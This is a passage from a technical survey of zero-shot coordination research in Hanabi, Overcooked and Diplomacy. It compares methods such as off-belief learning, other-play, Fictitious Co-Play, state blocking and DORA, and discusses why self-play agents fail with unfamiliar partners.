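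Suppose the agents start to develop a code in which a blue hint means "play your second card". In self-play, the code could work because the sender uses it only when the second card is playable. Off-belief learning replaces the receiver's real hand with an imaginary one that has to fit only what the hint literally says. The second card in that hand is often unplayable, and playing it then loses a life. The receiver therefore learns to ignore the code, which leaves the sender no reason to use it.

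This also explains why the method aims at a unique policy. On the last turn, $B_0$ gives the probabilities of the hidden cards, so every action has a definite value. Once the last turn's actions are fixed, the program can calculate the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start, as in backward induction. In self-play, by contrast, several codes can be self-consistent, because the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner gives it, and the best time to give it depends on how the receiver will interpret it.

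Two actions could still have the same value. Hu and colleagues therefore give each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, where $T$ is a small positive number, so better actions are more likely and equally good ones are equally likely. Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ and $T$ completely determine $\pi_1$, so two designers who use the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ and calculate exactly will get the same policy.

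The proof requires that players take turns. In the lever game, where both players choose at once, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on any lever. If the players choose one after the other without seeing each other's choices, the second player assumes that the first chose at random, so the second has no reason to prefer any lever.

### What off-belief learning costs

The first policy, level 1, averaged 20.92 in self-play, about three points below the best self-play agents. It ignores the extra information in its partner's choices. For example, it may give hints mainly about useful cards, but a level-1 partner won't infer that a hinted card is useful. A player who made this inference could do better, so the level-1 policy need not be a Nash equilibrium. Hu and colleagues get a unique policy by dropping the requirement that each player's strategy be a best response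 to the other's.

Repeating the process recovers most of the lost points. Level 2 interprets past moves as if level 1 had made them, so it can infer that a partner probably hinted a card because it was useful. Level 3 does the same with level 2, and so on. If the policy eventually stops changing from one level to the next, it is approximately an equilibrium.

The researchers trained each method below five times, except the baseline, for which they used the 12 agents from 2020. Lost games count as 0. Clone Bot learned to imitate people's moves on an online game site.

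| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

By level 4, off-belief learning has almost no disadvantage in self-play and loses only 0.34 points in cross-play. Agents from different runs can now make inferences from each other's moves because they built those inferences from the same starting point. The designers still have to agree on the method, the starting policy and the number of levels.

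A partner who did not learn this way can still be difficult to play with. With an agent that used mainly colour hints, the score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With one that used mainly rank hints, it rose to 15.99 at level 2 and then fell to 14.46 at level 4. Agents at higher levels interpret more of a partner's behaviour, which helps only if the partner behaves roughly as predicted.

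### Human-like partners in 2025

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test in which programs called *human proxies* stand in for people. The proxies first learned to imitate players' moves in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitation.

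The second stage was necessary because imitation alone was brittle. In three-player games, the imitators lost all their lives in about 71% of games with one another, while the finished proxies did so in about 0.3%. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves in human games they hadn't trained on. The other 37% of their predictions weren't necessarily unlike human play, because many positions have more than one reasonable move. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies with real people. The proxies also learned from a community that shares a published set of conventions, so they don't represent people in general.

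Other researchers can play 1,000 games with the proxies through a server but cannot download them. They can train on a small public set of 3,079 human games. The first leaderboard included these average scores, with lost games counted as 0:

| Agent playing with the human proxies | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator, public games only | 19.41 | 11.89 |
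| Agent trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play, public games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone, public games only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator, all the human games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The two-player off-belief agent was the one from 2021, with no further training and no human data, so its higher score of 21.04, compared with 16.76 with Clone Bot, reflects the change of partner. These proxies had gone through a second stage of training to make them more robust.

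An agent that had learned from all the human games scored about 1.5 points higher, so knowing the partner's habits is valuable here. With only the small sample of public games, the same approach scored lower than off-belief learning, which used no human games.

Other-play had a median score of 19 in two-player games, five points above its average. It worked reasonably well with the proxies in most games, but games that ended very badly lowered its average.

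### Symmetries that an agent can discover

Other-play left some conventions in place because rearranging the colours does not turn one into another. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) widens the set of relabellings. Suppose two players get 1 point immediately if both choose left, or 1 point on the next turn if both choose right. Two strangers could easily choose different plans. Swapping left and right is not one of other-play's symmetries, because it changes when the points arrive. The wider set includes this swap because it turns one best plan into another with the same total payoff.

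An *expected-return symmetry* is any relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones. The exact definition also requires the policies to explore a little, so that it covers unusual situations. All ordinary symmetries are expected-return symmetries.

Each agent has to find them for itself. In Hanabi, it first trains six self-play policies. It then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still score well. It tries this with 64 random swaps, keeps the 11 relabellings that preserve the score best, and uses them for other-play. Muglich and colleagues did this independently for five agents and compared them with five agents from each of two other methods:

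| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 discovered symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Agents trained with the discovered symmetries scored 13 points higher in cross-play than those trained with the exact colour symmetries, and almost as high in self-play. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had a median cross-play score of only 0.12, which suggests that lost games count as 0.

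Other-play scored 8.61 here, much lower than its 15.32 in 2020 or 21.77 in 2021. The three experiments used different base learning methods and networks, and the 2021 score also involved the auxiliary task. An other-play score therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training, and the improvement to 21.64 is convincing mainly because Muglich and colleagues held the base method fixed. The 21.64 also comes from agents that all learned in the same way, not from play with people.

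### Language models as teammates

Language models offer another approach, because they learn from human writing and can play Hanabi without having trained on it together. Early attempts played poorly. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models, BERT and DistilBERT, averaged about 10 points after training on Hanabi games, and a version of GPT-2 averaged about 4.5. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that GPT-4 fell far short of playing well by itself, and instead presents a specialised agent trained to play by reading the game as text.

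*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, and losing teams kept their points. The best models, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the program running the game listed what each card could still be. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23, and the specialised text-reading agent scores at least 20 in teams of two to four. The models named in the paper all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

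Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. When the models had to keep their own notes instead of receiving the list, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7. A model that forgets a hint can fail even if it understands its partner's conventions.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games show why the partner and the scoring rule both matter:

| Test | Partner | Score for a lost game | Average |
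|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues, simple prompt | A copy of itself | Points so far | 14.2 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, game state only | Human proxy | 0 | 5.43 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, conventions described | Human proxy | 0 | 9.91 |

Some of the drop from 14.2 to 5.43 may come from the stricter scoring rather than a failure to coordinate. The median with the proxies was 0 in both tests, so at least half the games ended with no points. Describing the proxies' conventions in the prompt raised the average by 4.5 points under the same scoring rule, which is better evidence than the drop that the model had been misreading its partner. In three-player games, though, the description made almost no difference (14.38 without it and 14.62 with it). Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games for these tests, instead of the usual 1,000.

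Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in the same team. When the models kept their own notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. In the five-player games, the single Grok 3 Mini took a fifth of the turns and raised the score by about 1.7 points. By contrast, the 2020 baseline agents' score had fallen from 23.97 to 2.52 when they played with unfamiliar partners.

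The two models may have been compatible because neither had learned a private Hanabi code with a training partner, and both could draw on ordinary human ways of giving hints. They also started from much lower scores, and letting losing teams keep their points would hide some of the damage from a misunderstanding. Ramesh and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one pair of models. They also saw models develop different habits from identical instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any.

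## Overcooked and the question of what fails

In Hanabi, players can't interpret a hint without some idea of how their partner gives hints. The standard version of the cooking game Overcooked doesn't have this problem, because both players see the whole kitchen. Yet agents trained in self-play often do badly with new partners in Overcooked too, and researchers disagree about why.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the research version, a simplified form of a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is directly in front. A game lasts 400 steps, and there are five kitchens:

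| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a narrow loop and can go round it either way |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and deliver soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

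Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail here because another player's mistake helps a program in competition but hurts it in cooperation. In their zero-sum example, the program makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its human opponent errs. In their common-interest example, it makes the move that leads to 8 points if the person replies well, but the person errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

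The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in groups of three that learned by playing with one another. For comparison, they also trained agents to work with people. They collected about 16 games between people for each layout, split the records in two, and trained a program on each half to imitate the players. One program was the training partner for the agents meant to work with people, and the other was the human proxy for testing.

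The self-play and group-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves and much worse with the proxy. An agent trained with the proxy itself scored far higher with it, so the proxy's poor play wasn't the only reason for the drop. The agent trained with the other imitator came closer to that score than the self-play and group-trained agents did.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitator did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed games in which people mostly tested or obstructed the agent. With those games included, its lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The differences were smaller than when the agents played with the proxy, perhaps because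 people learned to work around an agent's habits.

### Incompatible conventions or unfamiliar situations

Some of the failures looked like the two drivers' collision. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction for any given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way.

In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. This could be a clash of conventions, but it could also be *brittleness*, meaning the agent fails because it is in a situation it never met in training. An agent that has never seen soup in the bottom pot may not respond sensibly to it, even if it has no preference between the pots.

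Carroll and colleagues thought this second explanation unlikely. Agents trained in a group should have been more robust, but they had the same trouble. So did a planning program that recalculated the best joint plan after every step and could therefore start from any position. Neither result rules the explanation out. A group of three offers little variety, and the planner failed largely because its plans relied on its partner moving as efficiently as it did. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points.

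Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *OvercookedV2*. They first showed that brittleness alone can produce very low cross-play scores. In their Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Unlike with Lewis's flags, the rules fix what each bulb means, so the players need no code. Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

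In Overcooked, ten agents trained by ordinary self-play and another ten trained by self-play from more varied starting positions. To collect these positions, the second ten played with one another, and every tenth position from their games was saved. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, starting its games from the saved positions. This process was repeated ten times during training, and two different agents never learned together.

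| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination, varied starts removed most of the gap. In the other two layouts, cross-play scores more than doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations causes most of the failures, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

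The conclusion is strongest for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to settle on a direction, a gap of 71 points remains. The saved positions also came from games among the same ten agents that later played the test, so each agent had practised getting out of the difficult positions its test partners would cause. Two designers working separately could not give their agents this practice.

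The two explanations also overlap when everything is visible. Two cooks who meet head-on in the ring have chosen incompatible routes, but each can see the other, and one can turn back. An agent that has practised such meetings may lose a few steps, while one that hasn't may be stuck for the rest of the game. Gessler and colleagues point out that players who see the whole state can work out the best joint plans again from their current position, so they fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. A receiver who misreads a flag can't recover this way, because they can't see anything that reveals the mistake.

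### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues therefore added hidden information. In OvercookedV2, the cooks see only the part of the kitchen near them, and a randomly drawn three-ingredient recipe appears on a sign that one cook may be unable to see. A narrow view alone would not be enough, because two partners could memorise a fixed sequence of moves if every game began the same way and nothing in it were random.

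The new version has three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a harder form. In the *grounded coordination* layouts, the cook who sees the recipe can give up a few points to press a button that shows it to the other. The *test-time protocol* layouts have no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to use this feedback to agree on signals during the game, much as players of the repeated lever game use earlier rounds. The *demo cook* layouts have neither the button nor the feedback, so one cook has to show the other what to make by starting to cook it.

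Wrong deliveries could cost points, so scores could fall below zero. These are the cross-play averages for ten agents per method:

| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, harder | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, harder | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
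| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, harder | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

With their own training partners, the self-play agents scored between 145 and 194. Many had learned private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stood still or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from varied starting positions helped a lot in the simple demo cook layout, so brittleness explains part of the failure there. It helped little in most other layouts, because practising from more positions doesn't teach an agent another agent's code.

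Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to find the button, which provides grounded information, but to struggle in the test-time layouts, where the cooks have no such information to begin with. They did not include off-belief learning in their comparison.

### Training with a varied population

Fictitious Co-Play, the last method in the table, comes from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It starts by training 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different conventions. It keeps three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where the agent earned half its final score, and the finished agent. A new agent then learns to play with all 96 versions, which no longer change. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are these partners, the new agent looks for the strategy $x$ that maximises

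$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u(x, y_k).$$

Since the partners will not adapt to the new agent, it has to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues tested it in the five kitchens with partners it hadn't trained with. They also tested a version trained only with the 32 finished agents. The scores are average numbers of soups delivered in a game of 540 steps:

| Test partner | All 96 versions | Finished agents only |
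|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both versions trained with the same 32 finished agents, so both encountered whatever conventions those agents had learned. The large drop in the second column suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice with clumsy partners, who leave onions in odd places and stand in the way. This fits the brittleness explanation, though half-trained agents may also have their own conventions.

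Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with agents from every training method. The Fictitious Co-Play agent was trained without any human games, yet its teams scored significantly higher than teams with an agent trained on human data. People also preferred it as a partner.

### When the new partner's convention is missing

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to maximise its average score with only the partners in its training population. If none of them uses a certain convention, training doesn't reward the agent for learning how to respond to it. In the lever game, training with partners who pull levers 1 to 6 doesn't help an agent when it meets one who always pulls lever 7.

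*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) gives an example in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and should each go to a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations. If separate training runs were equally likely to settle on each, a population of 32 runs would miss any particular assignment with probability $(23/24)^{32}$, or about 26%. Lewis's game with ten signals has millions of perfect codes, and a population of 32 would contain almost none of them.

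Agents can see everything in the destination game, yet those trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play and 236 in cross-play. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play. An agent could in principle watch where the others are heading and take the destination left over, but these agents had not learned to do so reliably.

A bigger population can help, but it takes more computing resources to train and may not keep improving results. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduced the resources needed by letting all the partners share most of one neural network. In five-player Hanabi, they tested their agents with partners trained by ordinary self-play. The average score was 6.18 after training with a population of 2, 11.35 with 5, 11.39 with 8 and 9.10 with 15. Two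 other population methods also did worse at 15 than at 8. Each result comes from only four training runs and the scores varied a lot, so the decline from 8 to 15 is less certain than the gain from 2 to 5.

Kang and colleagues instead make the training partners differ in more useful ways. Their method, *state blocking*, picks a situation in the game and deducts points from a partner for coming near it, so the partner has to find another way to do the job, such as a different route round the kitchen. The method gradually avoids blocking essential situations, such as picking up a dish, because that would produce partners who can't cook. The main agent plays half its training games with these partners and half with copies of itself, and it isn't told what is blocked.

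In the destination game, state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The table gives its cross-play scores in four of the kitchens, with ten training runs per method:

| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

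The gain in Coordination Ring is the most striking, since none of the other methods Kang and colleagues tried scored above 175. But state blocking still scored 78 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Counter Circuit. Its settings were tuned separately for each game, which may have given it some advantage.

The partners in this table came from other runs of the same method, but Kang and colleagues report that state blocking also did best with agents trained by other methods. In a test with 40 people, state blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

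The self-play column differs greatly from Gessler and colleagues' results, although both teams used versions of the same learning algorithm. In Forced Coordination, for example, the average cross-play score is 10 in this table and 138 in their results. How badly self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners evidently depends on training details, so improvements can be compared only within one experiment.

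### Working out the partner's habits during play

Even a training population that contains the right convention helps only if the agent can tell which partner it has met. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained with many partners tends to learn a single strategy that works tolerably with all of them.

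They illustrate this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 if he opts out. He sees the number at the end of the round in every case. Suppose Alice keeps to one code that gives each number its own signal, and all 24 such codes are equally likely. If Bob never adapts, his best option is to opt out every time and score 0, because blind guesses average −0.5. If he instead opts out only when a signal is new to him, he opts out of three rounds, can then work out the fourth signal by elimination, and averages about 13 points. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, a single agent coped well with a small pool of Alices but adapted less and less as the pool grew.

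Their alternative sorts the training partners into groups whose members play well together and trains a specialist agent for each group. During a game, it uses *theory of mind*, which means reasoning about what someone else believes or intends. Neural networks predict what the partner is trying to do, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One network is trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. The program switches to the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network. It starts with a random specialist because it hasn't yet seen the partner act.

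Ni and colleagues tested this in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten new partners. Switching between specialists equalled or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of the kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In Counter Circuit, they varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but switching between specialists improved more. All the test partners were programs with the same kind of training as the pool, self-play with random extra rewards that gave each program particular habits. A person might not resemble any of the groups.

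A cook can also walk out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to keep estimating where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. During training, the program compares these estimates with the partner's real position and actions. During play, the agent has only its own view and its memory. It can still make a reasonable guess without a shared code, because a cook who disappeared round a corner two steps ago can't have gone far. Guessing a hidden recipe is different because the agent may have to interpret an arbitrary signal.

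Yang and colleagues mainly used a similar game about making burritos, in which each agent sees a 7-by-7 area around itself. The average scores below are for games with 12 unfamiliar programs, chosen for their varied habits:

| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | Best earlier method | Predicting the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 141.6 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Hallway | 57.1 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Forced coordination | 21.9 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
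| Ring | 48.3 | 77.3 | 125.8 |

The lead in forced coordination is well within the margin of error. Part of the improvement elsewhere came from better training partners. In the open layout, the better partners alone raised the score from 163.3 to 181.6, and adding the estimates of position and behaviour raised it to 249.0. When the researchers switched off the estimates in a trained agent, its score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight.

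In Overcooked's Counter Circuit, with a 5-by-5 view, the method averaged 402 points, compared with 350 for the better of two earlier methods. Yang and colleagues also had 66 people play the burrito game with all three agents. People scored highest with the one that predicted its partner, and most often ranked it the easiest to cooperate with.

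## Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, compete for control of the continent. A popular two-player version uses the same map and nearly the same rules. Researchers have trained a program for each version by the same method, so the number of players is almost the only difference between the two cases. The two-player program beat top humans. The seven-player program did worse than average among agents that had learned from human games, and even worse among copies of a program trained the same way in a separate run.

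### Orders that have to match

The map has 75 locations, and 34 of them are *supply centres*. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and the first to control 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to dislodge a defender. In *no-press* Diplomacy, the version used in most of these experiments, the players can't talk.

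Support works only if it exactly matches the other unit's order. Suppose France and Italy each have an army next to a centre that a single Austrian army is defending. They can take it together in two ways:

| | Italy moves in | Italy supports France's move |
|---|---|---|
| France moves in | Both attacks fail | France takes the centre |
| France supports Italy's move | Italy takes the centre | Nothing happens |

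The two plans are incompatible, like the two drivers' equilibria. France and Italy also disagree about which plan is better, because each wants the centre.

If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. Subtracting that share from each score makes the game zero-sum, even though players can hardly make progress without cooperating.

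### DORA with two players

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so one neural network proposes up to 50 sets for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. Regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and DORA draws its orders from that equilibrium. During training, the first network learns to propose the orders that the equilibrium uses, and the second learns to predict the equilibrium's value.

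DORA also looks for good orders that the network has missed by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. Such orders can be rare. In one position from a game with an earlier version, Austria had more than 4 million possible sets of orders, and only two of them could dislodge a French army and cut off its retreat. The program had considered neither, but people found them quickly.

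In the two-player version, one player controls France and the other Austria. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact form of their method reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games like this one. DORA relies on neural networks and a small sample of orders, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Five leading players of the two-player version, including the one then ranked first, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for an overall average of 87%. The researchers then adjusted for luck. After each turn, they compared the orders DORA drew at random with the average of those it could have drawn, given what the opponent did, and subtracted the difference. This reduced the average to 78%, still far above an even score.

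DORA was nevertheless far from equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues kept its strategy fixed and trained an opponent to beat it, starting from DORA's networks. The opponent won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra orders during play. Calculated as for KataGo, DORA's exploitability was at least 40.5 percentage points without the extra search, so the minimax guarantee can't explain its success against people. DORA could succeed just by being stronger than its opponents, because it didn't have to match its orders to anyone else's.

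### DORA with seven players

The seven-player DORA learned by the same method, with a few changes to reduce computation. It used a smaller network, started training without the search for missed orders, and estimated some averages from samples because seven players have too many joint choices to list.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with SearchBot. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which first learned to imitate people from 46,148 human games. On each turn, it uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium for that turn, assuming that everyone will play as the imitation model would on later turns. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot had an average score of 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

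In each test below, one agent played with six copies of another. The *human-started agent* learned by nearly the same method as DORA, but its networks were first trained on human games, and a fixed model that imitated human play proposed the orders during training.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
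| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

These results don't fit a simple ranking by strength. SearchBot scored very poorly among DORAs, yet DORA was below average among SearchBots. The human-started agent and DORA each failed among copies of the other. The two DORA runs differed only in their random starting points, and each scored far below 14.3% when alone among copies of the other.

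### Incompatible equilibria or unfamiliar positions

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate training runs probably reach different, incompatible equilibria. For example, a group of agents might always attack with one unit and support with another, and a newcomer with the opposite habit would give orders that don't fit with theirs. As in Overcooked, the cause could instead be brittleness, since an agent among six strangers may face positions it never saw in training.

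The matches between DORA runs don't settle this. They make a difference in skill an unlikely explanation, but in Gessler and colleagues' Button Game, agents from separate runs failed together without any conflict of conventions. Some further results from Bakhtin and colleagues are more informative:

| Single agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-started, fixed proposals | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
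| Human-started, fixed proposals | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| Human-started, changing proposals | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| Human-started, changing proposals | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| From scratch, no search for missed orders | 300,000 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| The same agent, then trained with that search | 360,000 | 21.9% | 8.0% |

DipNet is an earlier program that imitates people. In the first four rows, agents that started from human play got worse with human-like partners as they kept training. This is what one would expect if they were drifting towards conventions of their own, or if self-play gave them less and less practice in human-like positions.

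The last two rows favour the second explanation, plain weakness. The search for missed orders gives an agent no information about human conventions, yet brief training with it more than doubled the agent's score among SearchBots. So at least part of the earlier shortfall must have had a cause other than a clash of conventions.

However, DORA won the two-player game even against unfamiliar opponents. The people it played had learned the game independently and must often have led it into positions unusual in self-play. This is some evidence that unfamiliar positions are not the whole explanation. But the two-player program had a larger network, and the trained opponent showed that it too had serious weaknesses.

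Gray and colleagues ran SearchBot's equilibrium search twice, independently, on the same turn and averaged the two sets of strategies. The average was about as close to equilibrium as either set alone, which suggests that separate searches find compatible equilibria when they start from the same model of human play. If so, DORA's conventions, and any incompatibility they cause, probably come from what its networks learn over many games rather than from the search on each turn.

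Both explanations probably contribute. One could separate them by counting how often an agent supports a move that the other unit doesn't make. One could also train DORA from positions in other agents' games, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked, and see how much of the gap remains.

### What a third player changes

Even without any clash of conventions, an equilibrium strategy may not be safe when there are more than two players. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a three-player example. Player A either relaxes or defends. Players B and C each choose whether to attack A or each other. An attack earns 1 from its target, but it fails if A is defending or if B and C attack each other. The table gives the payoffs of A, B and C, in that order, when A relaxes:

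| | C attacks B | C attacks A |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks C | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| B attacks A | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In one equilibrium, A relaxes while B and C attack each other. A gets 0 and would also get 0 by defending. If B alone switched to attacking A, B would win 1 from A but lose 1 to C, so B has no reason to switch. The same is true of C.

This equilibrium gives A a payoff of 0 but doesn't guarantee it. If B and C both switch, A loses 2 and they gain 1 each. With two players, Column could lower Row's payoff only by gaining the same amount, so Row was safe because Column had no profitable switch. Here B can lower A's payoff by 1 without gaining anything, because C gains that 1.

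A does have a safe option, since defending guarantees 0. In Diplomacy, a player's security level is probably close to zero, because no set of orders is likely to hold off six opponents who act together. Six copies of one program come close to acting together even without an agreement. Their orders come from the same training, so their moves and supports tend to match each other's and not the newcomer's.

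### Why self-play worked in six-player poker

Self-play can work with more than two players, as it did in poker. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em through self-play and beat professionals. As in seven-player Diplomacy, no theorem guaranteed that self-play would succeed. MacQueen and Wright try to identify the property that determines whether it works in a multiplayer game.

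Players who reach low regret by learning together can be coordinated in a way that disappears when they separate. Suppose the two mixed-motive drivers from the first section have learned to alternate, both keeping left one day and both keeping right the next. Each averages 1.5 and would do much worse by always choosing the same side, so neither has any regret. But viewed alone, each driver simply keeps left half the time. If each instead tosses a coin to choose a side, they crash half the time and average −4.25. Coin-tossing isn't even an equilibrium, since the first driver would get −4 by always keeping left.

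Game theorists call the alternating arrangement a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It specifies how often each combination of choices occurs, and no player could gain by committing in advance to a single choice. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can choose independently without harm. MacQueen and Wright look for games with more players where the same is nearly true.

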